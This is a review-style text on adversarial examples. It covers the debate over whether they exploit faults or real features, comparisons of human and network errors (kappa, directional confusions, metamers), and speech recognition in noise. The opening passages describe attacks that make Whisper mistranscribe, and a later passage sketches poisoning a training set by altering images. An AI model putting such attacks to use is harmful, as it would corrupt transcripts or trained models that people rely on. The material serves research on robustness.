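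Whisper tolerates random noise, so one defence adds such noise to every recording before transcription, which partly masks the calculated change. For Whisper base, this lowered the error rate under attack from 80.4 to 21.4 percent, but it raised the error rate on unaltered recordings from 3.4 to 9.6 percent.

More recent papers suggest the problem remains. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) built on earlier work in which one short sound made Whisper end its transcripts too early, and studied whether such attacks could be made harder to notice. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) still describes Whisper as highly vulnerable, and repeats that coping with natural noise does not make a recogniser robust to attack. Most of this evidence concerns Whisper, whose weights anyone can download, so it does not show how well closed recognisers would resist such attacks.

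*Beyond Waveform Robustness* also points out that most defences assume an attacker adds a small change to an existing waveform. The paper instead looks for failures among newly synthesised versions of the same speech, which keep the words but can differ from the original waveform by far more than these defences allow for. A defence can therefore work against every small change to a recording and still fail on another recording that listeners would transcribe the same way.

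## Are adversarial examples mistakes, or real patterns that people do not use?

A small calculated change to a picture can make a network call a dog a cat. The change may exploit a fault in that one network, which retraining might remove, or it may add a faint pattern that real pictures of cats also contain but that people do not use. Researchers have produced adversarial examples of both kinds, and the standard attacks use real patterns, but researchers still disagree about how general those patterns are. People respond to some of the same changes, but usually far more weakly than networks do.

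### Faint patterns that predict the label

The best-known argument for real patterns comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average over all pictures is zero. With two classes, let y be +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". A feature is useful if

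average of y × f(x) > 0

which means that the number tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. The feature is also robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change d to every picture:

average of [ minimum over d of y × f(x + d) ] > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. Suppose every cat picture contained the same speckle pattern, which made some pixels 2 steps lighter and the others 2 steps darker on the usual scale of 255, and every dog picture contained the reverse. No person would notice, but a network that added up thousands of pixels with the right signs could detect it. An attacker who may change each value by 8 steps could replace a cat's pattern with a dog's pattern three times as strong.

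Training rewards a network for relying on predictive patterns that people do not use, just as it rewards using the pasture behind a cow to identify the cow. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in five steps:

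1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.
2. They changed each training picture slightly until this classifier put it in a chosen wrong class, such as "cat" for a dog.
3. They gave the altered picture the wrong class as its label. To a person, it was a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on only these altered pictures and wrong labels.
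5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

In one version, they picked the wrong label at random for each picture. In the other, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so all dogs might become "cat" and all cats "bird". They repeated both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
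|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures right. A network that learned from the visible objects in the fixed version would do even worse, because it would call every dog a cat. The new network recognised more than 40 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. No person could have learned to do this from the training set, so the network must have learned from the alterations. If the alterations had exploited only a quirk of the first classifier, the new network would have learned that quirk and nothing about real cats. Its success with real cats implies that ordinary pictures of cats contain some of the same patterns as the alterations.

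Shared patterns would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures with fixed wrong labels. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

The result suggests a way to attack anyone who trains on other people's pictures, as Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. An attacker could leave all the labels correct and alter only the pictures, each towards another class. By the same logic, a network trained on them would learn to mislabel ordinary pictures. Nakkiran calculates from the table that it would give them the attacker's chosen wrong label 43.7 percent of the time.

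### Faults exist too

Nakkiran's main point was that some adversarial examples really do come from faults. His comment appeared in August 2019 in the online journal Distill, with several others and a reply. He looked for changes that would fool one network f but leave ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design unaffected:

minimise over ‖d‖ ≤ ε: L(f, x + d, wrong class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + d, correct class)

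where L is the loss. The second term penalises any change that makes the other ten networks less sure of the correct class, so it should keep out patterns that networks generally associate with the wrong one. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels on CIFAR-10.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
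| Network trained on the altered pictures gives ordinary ones the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same network gives ordinary pictures the fixed wrong label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His alterations fooled the network under attack almost every time, but a new network learned nothing about the correct classes from them. It learned from the visible objects instead, so it repeated the wrong labels. With the standard attack, the new network learned from both the faint patterns and the visible objects, and the objects had more influence in this test. When he limited the overall size of the change rather than the change to each number, the patterns had slightly more influence than the objects, with 33.2 percent correct labels and 27.3 percent wrong ones. How much a network learns from the patterns therefore depends on the kind of attack.

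Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even if its data contain no fragile patterns. He trained a network to tell all-white pictures from all-black ones, after adding some noise to the pixels and mislabelling a tenth of the pictures. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white. A ResNet trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed under changes of 0.01. After one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the same network was robust.

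Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted these results. They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from real patterns, so removing a model's faults would not eliminate them all. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer to other models nor work as training data, as their explanation of transfer predicts. Later work distinguishes the two sources. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

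### How real are the patterns?

Two other comments in Distill questioned what the new network had learned. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), suggests that the alterations may have added faint traces of features that people do use, such as the typical colours of the new class. Goh tested this by training a simple linear classifier on the altered pictures, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. With random wrong labels, it got 23.5 percent of ordinary pictures right, so features that people use explain some of the original result. With fixed wrong labels, it got 6.81 percent right, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-label results in Ilyas and colleagues' table, though lower, are therefore better evidence that the network learned patterns people do not use.

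Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying is compatible with their claim. A classifier that associates green with frogs might label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such labels would also learn to associate green with frogs, and would get some real frogs right. It could do so only if the features it copied also worked on real pictures.

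A more serious challenge came from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They reasoned that a feature which captures something about a picture should help whatever a network is learning to do. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only networks trained with labels. Li and colleagues made one version of CIFAR-10 that contained mostly robust features and one that contained mostly non-robust ones. They trained encoders on each in four ways:

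- predicting labels
- matching two altered copies of the same picture
- filling in hidden patches
- removing noise

A linear probe then measured how well each encoder distinguished the classes.

The training method that did worst with the robust version kept 79 percent of the accuracy it achieved with ordinary pictures, while the one that did worst with the non-robust version kept 31 percent. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

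This result narrows the original claim but does not refute it. The patterns still predict the labels of new photographs, which mistakes would not do. But they came from a network trained with labels, so they were selected for predicting labels, and a method that never uses labels is less likely to learn them. They are also useful for fewer tasks than a shape or a patch of fur, which helps with almost any task involving pictures.

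The patterns also need not be completely unfamiliar to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A change too faint to look like whiskers could still trigger a detector for part of a whisker.

### How many pictures does a network accept as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples without reference to particular features. They study a network's perceptual manifold for a class c, the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence:

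{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

To collect members of this set, they begin with a picture of random noise and adjust it step by step to raise the probability of "cat", stopping when it passes 90 percent. They repeat this from many starting points and measure in how many directions the resulting pictures vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

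(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one of those ten directions has nine times the variance of each of the other nine, the ratio is 3.6, because that direction accounts for half of the total variance.

| Network | Numbers in each picture | Ratio for accepted inputs | Ratio for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
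| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP's ratios for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" were statistically indistinguishable from those for a string of random letters. The pictures CLIP matched to either kind of prompt looked like noise.

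Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set which extends in so many directions comes close to every possible picture, so a small step from any dog reaches it. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions among D numbers. For small d, the average squared distance from a random picture to the set is about

(D − d) / 6

because each direction in which the set does not extend adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With D = 3,072 and d = 10, the squared distance is about 510. With all 3,072 dimensions, it falls to about 50. That is still far more than the usual attack allows, since changing every number by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The model shows why a spread-out set is closer to everything, but not why it is close enough to make imperceptible attacks possible.

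Real networks fit the general idea. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and their accepted sets lay further from random pictures. The most robust networks still had average ratios of about 250, but some of their classes had lower ratios, and samples from those classes began to look like what they were meant to show. One network with a robust accuracy of 71 percent produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43 percent, the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 and all the samples looked like noise.

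### Is the comparison with people fair?

The figures for networks cover any input the network accepts, whereas those for people cover only photographs. People still call a photograph a cat after faint noise is added in any direction, so the set of pictures they would call a cat also extends in all 3,072 dimensions. The same is true of any network whose probabilities change gradually, however robust it is, because if it gives one picture a probability above 0.9, it does the same for every picture that is similar enough. A simple count of dimensions therefore can't distinguish people from networks.

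The participation ratio is less open to this objection because directions with little variation hardly affect it. Suppose cat photographs have a ratio of 10 and someone adds random noise with 1 percent of their total variance. The ratio would rise only to 10.2. Noise with as much variance as the photographs themselves would raise it to about 40, still far below 3,060.

The way the researchers collected the samples is a bigger problem. They started from random noise, which has a ratio close to 3,072 before any adjustment. A standard network accepts the noise as a cat after a very small adjustment, so the final samples are still almost the same noise. The figure of 3,060 therefore depends heavily on the starting point. If they had started from photographs of dogs and lorries, the samples would have stayed almost identical to those photographs, and the ratio would probably have been much lower.

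This also makes the test on 18 networks less independent than it seems. A fragile network classifies noise as a cat after a small change, which keeps the ratio high, while a robust one requires a larger change. Robust accuracy and the ratio may therefore partly measure the same property. For CLIP, the researchers counted only pictures whose similarity to the prompt was at least 0.6, but real photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a prompt such as "an image of a cat", so their set for "cat" leaves out ordinary photographs of cats.

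The experiment still shows that standard networks confidently classify a vast number of noise pictures as cats, though no person would. On these pictures, the machine's concept of a cat clearly differs from the human one. It is much less certain how large the difference is or whether it causes the vulnerability. Nobody can calculate, step by step, which noise would look most like a cat to a person, so there is no comparable figure for people.

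### Do the changes affect people?

Researchers can show people the pictures that fool networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed changes to pictures to have the best chance of fooling people. They calculated the changes using ten networks at once, and first blurred the networks' input as the eye does, more strongly towards the edge of the picture. The changes were visible, at up to 32 of 255 brightness steps. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and 38 people chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

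Elsayed and colleagues report that adversarial changes to pictures influenced the choices of people who saw them only briefly. Any disturbance might make a glimpsed picture harder to recognise, so as a control they added the calculated change upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but destroys most of its effect on networks. In another condition, neither of the answers offered was correct. For example, people might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the researchers altered it to push networks towards "dog". A preference for "dog" would show that the change pushed people towards a particular class.

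*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a matching design. The altered pictures caused more errors than the controls, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. When people had unlimited time to distinguish cats from dogs, they got 13.5 percent of the altered pictures wrong and 8.9 percent of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may arise partly because such large changes cover important details.

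They therefore tested smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, without a time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side, for example an omelette altered towards "cat" and one altered towards "truck". Some questions asked which looked more like a cat, and others which looked more like a truck. A person who just preferred the sharper picture would choose the same one for both questions.

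On average, people chose the predicted picture 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. With changes of just 2 steps, they chose it 52 percent of the time. A network that had not helped to create the changes chose it 85.3 percent of the time, a margin over chance nearly 18 times as large. People made few errors in naming the object, even with changes of 16 steps. The alterations slightly affect which omelette seems more cat-like, but they rarely stop people from recognizing it as an omelette.

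### Guessing what the machine saw

In Zhou and Firestone (2019), *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people agreed with networks much more often, but the task was easier. One set of 48 pictures contained abstract patterns that a network had labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". When 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one from the set, they picked the network's 74 percent of the time. In another experiment, people saw altered handwritten digits beside ordinary ones and tried to guess which wrong digit the machine had reported. Eighty-nine percent of them did better than chance.

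Most of the experiments asked people to predict the machine's answer, which they can do without being fooled themselves. But one version asked people only to say what the abstract pictures showed, choosing from all 48 labels, and 90 percent of them still agreed with the network more often than chance.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes the agreement mostly to educated guesses. A person who has to choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for a golden blob only needs to know what colour bagels are. When the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and possible answers, among other things, agreement fell almost to chance. Zhou and Firestone had tried to rule out such guesses by offering the network's second choice as the alternative, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still preferred the first choice for 71 percent of the pictures. Together, the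 studies suggest that people and networks share some cues, but that agreement reached 74 percent largely because the alternatives were easy to rule out.

### Changes calculated from more robust networks

These experiments used changes designed to fool ordinary networks, and such changes may miss people's own weaknesses. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* that small changes calculated from standard networks hardly affected what people reported seeing. Changes of the same size calculated from adversarially trained networks often altered what they reported, and could steer them towards a chosen class. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar effect in tiny pictures, where changes designed to fool a robust network sometimes meant that people could no longer see a horse either.

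Monkeys' brain cells also react to small calculated changes. *Adversarially Trained Neural Representations Are Already as Robust as Biological Neural Representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that neurons in the monkey visual system were about as sensitive to such changes as the units of adversarially trained networks. A monkey might still identify the object correctly, because the brain combines the signals of many neurons and errors in some may cancel out. But the finding makes it less plausible that primate vision is robust because its individual neurons are. Veerabadran and colleagues also describe earlier work in which researchers modelled face-selective neurons in monkeys and used the model to alter pictures. The alterations, which were not subtle, influenced both monkeys and people in the predicted direction.

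### Predictions that separate the explanations

About half of ordinary adversarial examples also fool a new network trained on the same data, although Nakkiran's specially constructed ones do not. This suggests that the ordinary ones are not just faults of individual networks. A fault in one network's weights would also not explain why people find an adversarially altered picture of an omelette more cat-like.

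If fragile patterns in the data cause adversarial examples, removing them should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. An ordinary network trained on these pictures was considerably more robust than usual. But when Li and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger attack, robust accuracy was only 12.37 percent in one case, even though they limited changes to 4/255, half the usual size. Encoders trained without labels on such pictures had almost no robustness. Either the rebuilt pictures still contained fragile patterns or the data are only part of the cause.

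If Salvatore and colleagues are right, shrinking a network's accepted set would make it robust, even if the training data still contained every fragile pattern. They object that reliance on particular features would not explain why robust networks have a narrower set as a whole. However, nobody had trained the 18 networks specifically to narrow that set, so the correlation cannot show whether narrowing it makes a network robust or merely accompanies robustness.

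If the patterns are fragments of features that people also use, changes that contain more recognisable structure should influence people more. Veerabadran and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared changes from a convolutional network with changes from a vision transformer, which relied slightly more on shape. The transformer's changes followed the edges in the picture more closely, and people more often judged them to resemble the intended class. Across pairs of pictures, the correlation between edge strength and people's preference was only 0.16, so edges explain a small part of that preference.

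## Do machines and people make the same mistakes?

Image networks that match people's accuracy still tend to fail on different pictures than people do, though often on the same pictures as one another. They also confuse classes in a different pattern than people do. Researchers have compared speech recognisers with human listeners less closely. The best recognisers now transcribe scripted English in noise more accurately than ordinary listeners do, and the kinds of audio processing that most reduce their accuracy also most reduce people's.

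### Counting shared errors

Suppose two observers each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. One recognizes objects by their outline and fails on 20 pictures in which something covers the object's edge. The other recognizes them by surface pattern and fails on 20 blurred pictures. Their accuracy is the same, but their concepts rest on different features, and the only sign of this in their answers is which pictures they get wrong.

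Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It ignores what the observers answered and records only whether they were right. Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers agree often by chance, because both are right most of the time. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated,

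expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that was possible. Statisticians call it Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers who are each right 80 percent of the time would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent of the pictures. If they agree on 76 percent, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, where 1 would mean that their errors overlap perfectly. Each of them gets 20 of 100 pictures wrong, and they share 8 of those errors instead of the 4 expected by chance. The outline observer and the pattern observer share no errors, so they agree on 60 percent of the pictures and their kappa is −0.25.

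Without the correction for chance, high agreement can be meaningless. Two observers who are each 95 percent accurate and have no errors in common still agree on 90 percent of the pictures.

A low kappa is better evidence that two observers use different features than a high kappa is that they use the same ones. Observers who use the same features in the same way should find the same pictures hard, so a kappa near zero suggests that they use different features or use them differently. But a high kappa could also arise because some pictures are hard for anyone, whatever features they use. Even two people with the same concept would not reach a kappa of 1, because people get distracted and guess. The kappa between a machine and a person is therefore best compared with the kappa between two people who saw the same pictures.

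### Networks agree with each other more than with people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows results for the 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, which give one object the surface texture of another. CORnet-S is modelled on the visual cortex and has feedback connections. Its developers had called it the best current model of object recognition in the primate brain.

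| Pair of observers | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S, which has feedback connections, made nearly the same errors as an ordinary network without them, and its errors were no closer to people's than AlexNet's were. On line drawings, agreement between networks and people was close to zero, and networks with better ImageNet scores did not agree with people more, although they did on silhouettes. The highest agreement for any pair, 0.793, was between two networks of different design, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. All of these networks had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, which may partly explain why they make similar errors.

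A year later, a larger study by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask. The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, but their errors still differed from people's. Most models continued to make errors similar to each other's, even when some had learned from labels and others had not. Training on more pictures, up to a billion, brought the models' errors closer to people's on some of the 17 sets but not on others.

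### Unequal accuracy puts a ceiling on kappa

Kappa is harder to interpret when one observer is much more accurate than the other. If their accuracies differ by 30 percentage points, they must disagree on at least 30 percent of the pictures, however similar their concepts are. The highest possible value is

maximum kappa = (1 − |p₁ − p₂| − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two observers who are right 80 and 20 percent of the time, the maximum kappa is 0.12. On the cue-conflict images, if shape counts as the correct answer, ResNet-50 is wrong far more often than people because it tends to follow texture. Its kappa of 0.068 may therefore not be far below the maximum, in which case it mostly repeats the information in the shape-bias score. The maximum explains less about the results on other pictures. On silhouettes, people were right 75 percent of the time and the networks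 54 percent on average, which would allow a kappa of about 0.56.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, examined this problem and gave kappa a more concrete meaning. If one observer copies another's result on a certain share of the pictures and is right or wrong independently on the rest, and both have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied. In the earlier example, an observer who copied a quarter of the results would agree on 76 percent of the pictures (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68), giving a kappa of 0.25. When the observers' accuracies differ, kappa reflects both the copying and the difference in accuracy. If one observer never errs, kappa is zero whatever the other one does.

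Klein and colleagues also calculated how much kappa varies by chance. With 400 pictures, the 95 percent confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the difference the 2021 study found between human-human and human-machine agreement. That study averaged over many conditions, so its main result is more reliable than any single value. When Klein and colleagues resampled its data 10,000 times, people still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. The ranking of models was less certain, because the intervals of neighbouring models all overlapped. In Brain-Score, which ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten might have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of around 75 percent.

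These limits also apply to LAION-C, the test with six artificial distortions on which the best models matched or beat the best people. Li and colleagues found kappas between people and models ranging from 0 to 0.4, about the same range as the earlier work found with older models. They conclude that models have become more accurate but not more human-like, and that the models probably use cues that people neglect, such as background pixels.

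The conclusion is plausible, but the range alone is weak support for it. The 19 people averaged 600 trials each, spread over many distortions and strengths. Li and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. On several distortions, the best model was also much more accurate than the best person. If a person gets 60 percent right and a model 90 percent, kappa cannot exceed 0.29. Some models may therefore have had low kappa because they made fewer errors than people, rather than because they made different ones.

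### Sorting pictures by how hard people find them

Averaging over distortions causes another problem, because the same setting can mean a light blur in one set and an unrecognisable picture in another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed human data from the 2021 study and placed all of its distortions on one scale of human difficulty. For each distortion at each strength, they computed

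difficulty score = (average L for distorted pictures − average L for undistorted pictures) / spread of L for undistorted pictures

where L = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) for each person, and the spread is the standard deviation. If average accuracy fell from about 95 to 80 percent, L would fall from 2.9 to 1.4. With a spread of 0.5, the score would be about −3. A more negative score means a harder condition.

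The scores fell into four groups. The easiest group contained undistorted and barely distorted pictures, and people did no better than guessing on the hardest. Xu and colleagues left the hardest group out of their comparison of models because even people hardly agreed with each other on those pictures. The two groups in between, which can be called moderate and severe, were the useful ones.

One study measured both error consistency and how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. With moderate distortions, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often made the same wrong choice, so the picture itself was probably misleading. With severe distortions, the errors depended more on the observer.

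To rank the models, Xu and colleagues divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people in the same condition. The order depended on difficulty:

- With moderate distortions, convolutional networks and models trained with captions, such as CLIP and BLIP, came closer to people than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate on clear pictures.
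- With severe distortions, the transformers were about level with the caption-trained models, and the convolutional networks fell behind both.

Under strong blur and noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was almost zero. The ceiling may again explain part of this, since a network that fails on nearly every picture can agree little with people who still recognise some of them. Ranking models on a single scale of how "human-like" their errors are would hide the reversal. In both groups, models trained on captions agreed more closely with people, but they also learned from a different amount and kind of pictures than the other models, so language may not be the cause.

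No model came near the level of agreement among people in either group. Only four people saw each condition, so individual values are uncertain, but the gap appeared across almost all models and distortions.

### Which class gets mistaken for which

Kappa treats all wrong answers alike. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a boat, kappa counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. It also doesn't measure the direction of a confusion, although an observer who often calls cats dogs may rarely call dogs cats.

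Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared these one-way confusions in people and networks. They used some 83,000 human answers to pictures from 16 classes, altered in 12 ways. For each observer and condition, let C(cat, dog) be the share of cat pictures that the observer called a dog. The imbalance for the pair is

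|C(cat, dog) − C(dog, cat)|

If a network calls 30 percent of cats dogs but only 2 percent of dogs cats, the imbalance is 0.28. Caglar and colleagues counted how many of the 120 possible pairs of 16 classes had any imbalance, which they call breadth, and measured its average size in those pairs, which they call strength.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: pairs with any imbalance | 71% | 54% |
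| Strength: average imbalance in those pairs | 0.042 | 0.141 |

People had many slight one-way confusions, while networks had fewer but much stronger ones. A network's wrong answers were mainly limited to a few classes, and its most common wrong answer changed more from one distortion to another than people's did.

Training on distorted pictures did not reproduce the human pattern. Networks trained on one type of distortion had an average imbalance of 0.030, and those trained on a mixture of noise types had one of 0.025, both below the human value. But the imbalances occurred in only 50 and 58 percent of the pairs, respectively. These networks matched people on a combined asymmetry score because their confusions were weaker and fewer.

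The same test also distinguishes people from models that look human-like when measured by kappa. Caglar and colleagues tested six of the models that rank highest on error consistency with people, including CLIP and a large vision transformer, and combined the answers for all strengths of each distortion. The models had an imbalance in 49.5 percent of pairs and people in 92.3 percent. The models' overall asymmetry was also higher than people's. A model can evidently fail on many of the same pictures as people and still give different wrong answers.

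The breadth figures deserve some caution because they count any difference, however tiny. An observer who gives more answers or makes more errors will therefore show imbalances in more pairs. Pooling several people's answers has the same effect, and individual people had lower breadth than the group. Strength is better evidence because pooling cannot explain why people's confusions look so mild. Each person's average imbalance was between 0.024 and 0.043, while the ordinary networks and those trained from scratch on distorted pictures ranged from 0.121 to 0.154. The comparison also covers only 16 broad classes, and nobody has collected matching human data for a longer list.

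### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Errors on recognisable pictures show only part of how two concepts differ. Another approach is to look for inputs that one observer treats as the same and another does not. For example, a screen can mix red and green light into a yellow that people cannot distinguish from pure yellow light, because both excite the colour receptors in the eye in the same way. Inputs that differ physically but are indistinguishable to a given observer are called metamers.

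Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise images and for networks that recognise spoken words. The procedure is the same for both senses:

1. Feed a natural picture or a recording of a word, x, into the network and record all the numbers f(x) at one chosen layer.
2. Start with random noise, x′, and compute f(x′) at the same layer.
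3. Adjust x′ in small steps to reduce the difference ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, until the two sets of numbers nearly match.
4. Check that the network gives x′ the same label as x, then ask people what they see or hear.

Later layers receive only the chosen layer's output, so they can hardly treat x and x′ differently. If the network discarded only details that do not matter to people, people should still recognise the cat or the word in x′.

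Feather and colleagues generated metamers, which are synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image or speech recording. People could usually recognise metamers matched at an early layer, but often could not recognise those matched at a late layer at all, for both images and speech. Other networks often failed to recognise them too. Each network had therefore learned to ignore differences that people and other networks do not, and that it did not need to ignore to do the task. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the network did.

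The search for a metamer starts from noise, as it did when Salvatore and colleagues collected pictures that a network classifies as a cat. The starting point surely affects what the final input looks like, but a metamer must reproduce the network's whole response at a layer, which is harder than reaching a high probability for one class. The network does not respond at that layer to the noise that remains.

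Metamers complicate the finding that networks fail alike. Two networks may share most of their errors on altered photographs, where both must identify the same damaged objects, and still accept different kinds of noise as objects. In both vision and hearing, a network's concept, whether of a cat or a word, includes inputs that a person would not recognize as examples of it. Such inputs would almost never appear in an ordinary test, so we can learn little from them about how often the network errs in use.

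### Listening in noise

Published comparisons of human and machine speech recognition mostly concern accuracy. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe English recordings that lasted 11 seconds on average. The energy of the speech ranged from slightly more than half that of the background noise to ten times as much. Listeners also heard versions that five speech-enhancement programs had cleaned up. They could pause and replay all the recordings.

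The table gives word accuracy, which is 100 percent minus the word error rate. The last two columns show the cleaned-up versions that people understood best and worst.

| Listener | Clean | Noisy | Best clean-up | Worst clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
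| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 83.0% | 64.4% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 71.2% | 59.7% |

Parakeet and the large Whisper model did better than people in every condition. In noise, people got 14 percent of the words wrong and Parakeet got 5 percent wrong. Whisper Base, a much smaller model, did about as well as people in noise and worse on some of the cleaned-up speech.

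The clean-up programs made speech harder to understand for people and for the best recognisers, but helped the two older ones. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the large recognisers were trained on plenty of noisy audio but little with the distortions these programs introduce. The seven conditions, from clean speech to the worst clean-up, had the same order of difficulty for Parakeet and the large Whisper model as for people. Across individual recordings, the two models' accuracy correlated with people's at 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for QuartzNet and wav2vec2.

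These correlations show that people and the better recognisers find similar recordings hard, but not that they miss the same words. The correlations also reflect differences between conditions, so they would be fairly high even if errors within each condition had little in common. A word-by-word version of kappa would be a better test, but this experiment did not include one.

People and machines clearly make some different kinds of errors. Human listeners could mark a passage as incomprehensible. Whisper models left out fewer words than the other recognisers but added more in heavy noise. In tests on a larger set of recordings, Whisper sometimes repeated itself so much that word accuracy fell to −2,061 percent, which means it added more than 20 words for each word spoken. De Oliveira and colleagues counted such results as zero in their averages, so the table understates the effect of rare,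 extreme failures.

The human figures also understate how well people can do. The participants came from diverse backgrounds and were not professional transcribers, and the sentences were mostly unrelated, which gave listeners less context.

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, found a similar but smaller advantage. They compared native British English listeners with versions of wav2vec2 and Whisper on speech produced with and without a face mask, in two types of background noise. People did better than every system except the large version of Whisper, which beat them in every condition except pub noise.

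Machines can therefore now recognize speech better than ordinary listeners when one adult speaks scripted English against background noise. The pub result suggests that this advantage may end when the noise includes other voices. These experiments also did not test young children's speech or informal conversation, where error rates are high.

### Voices, echoes and audio puzzles

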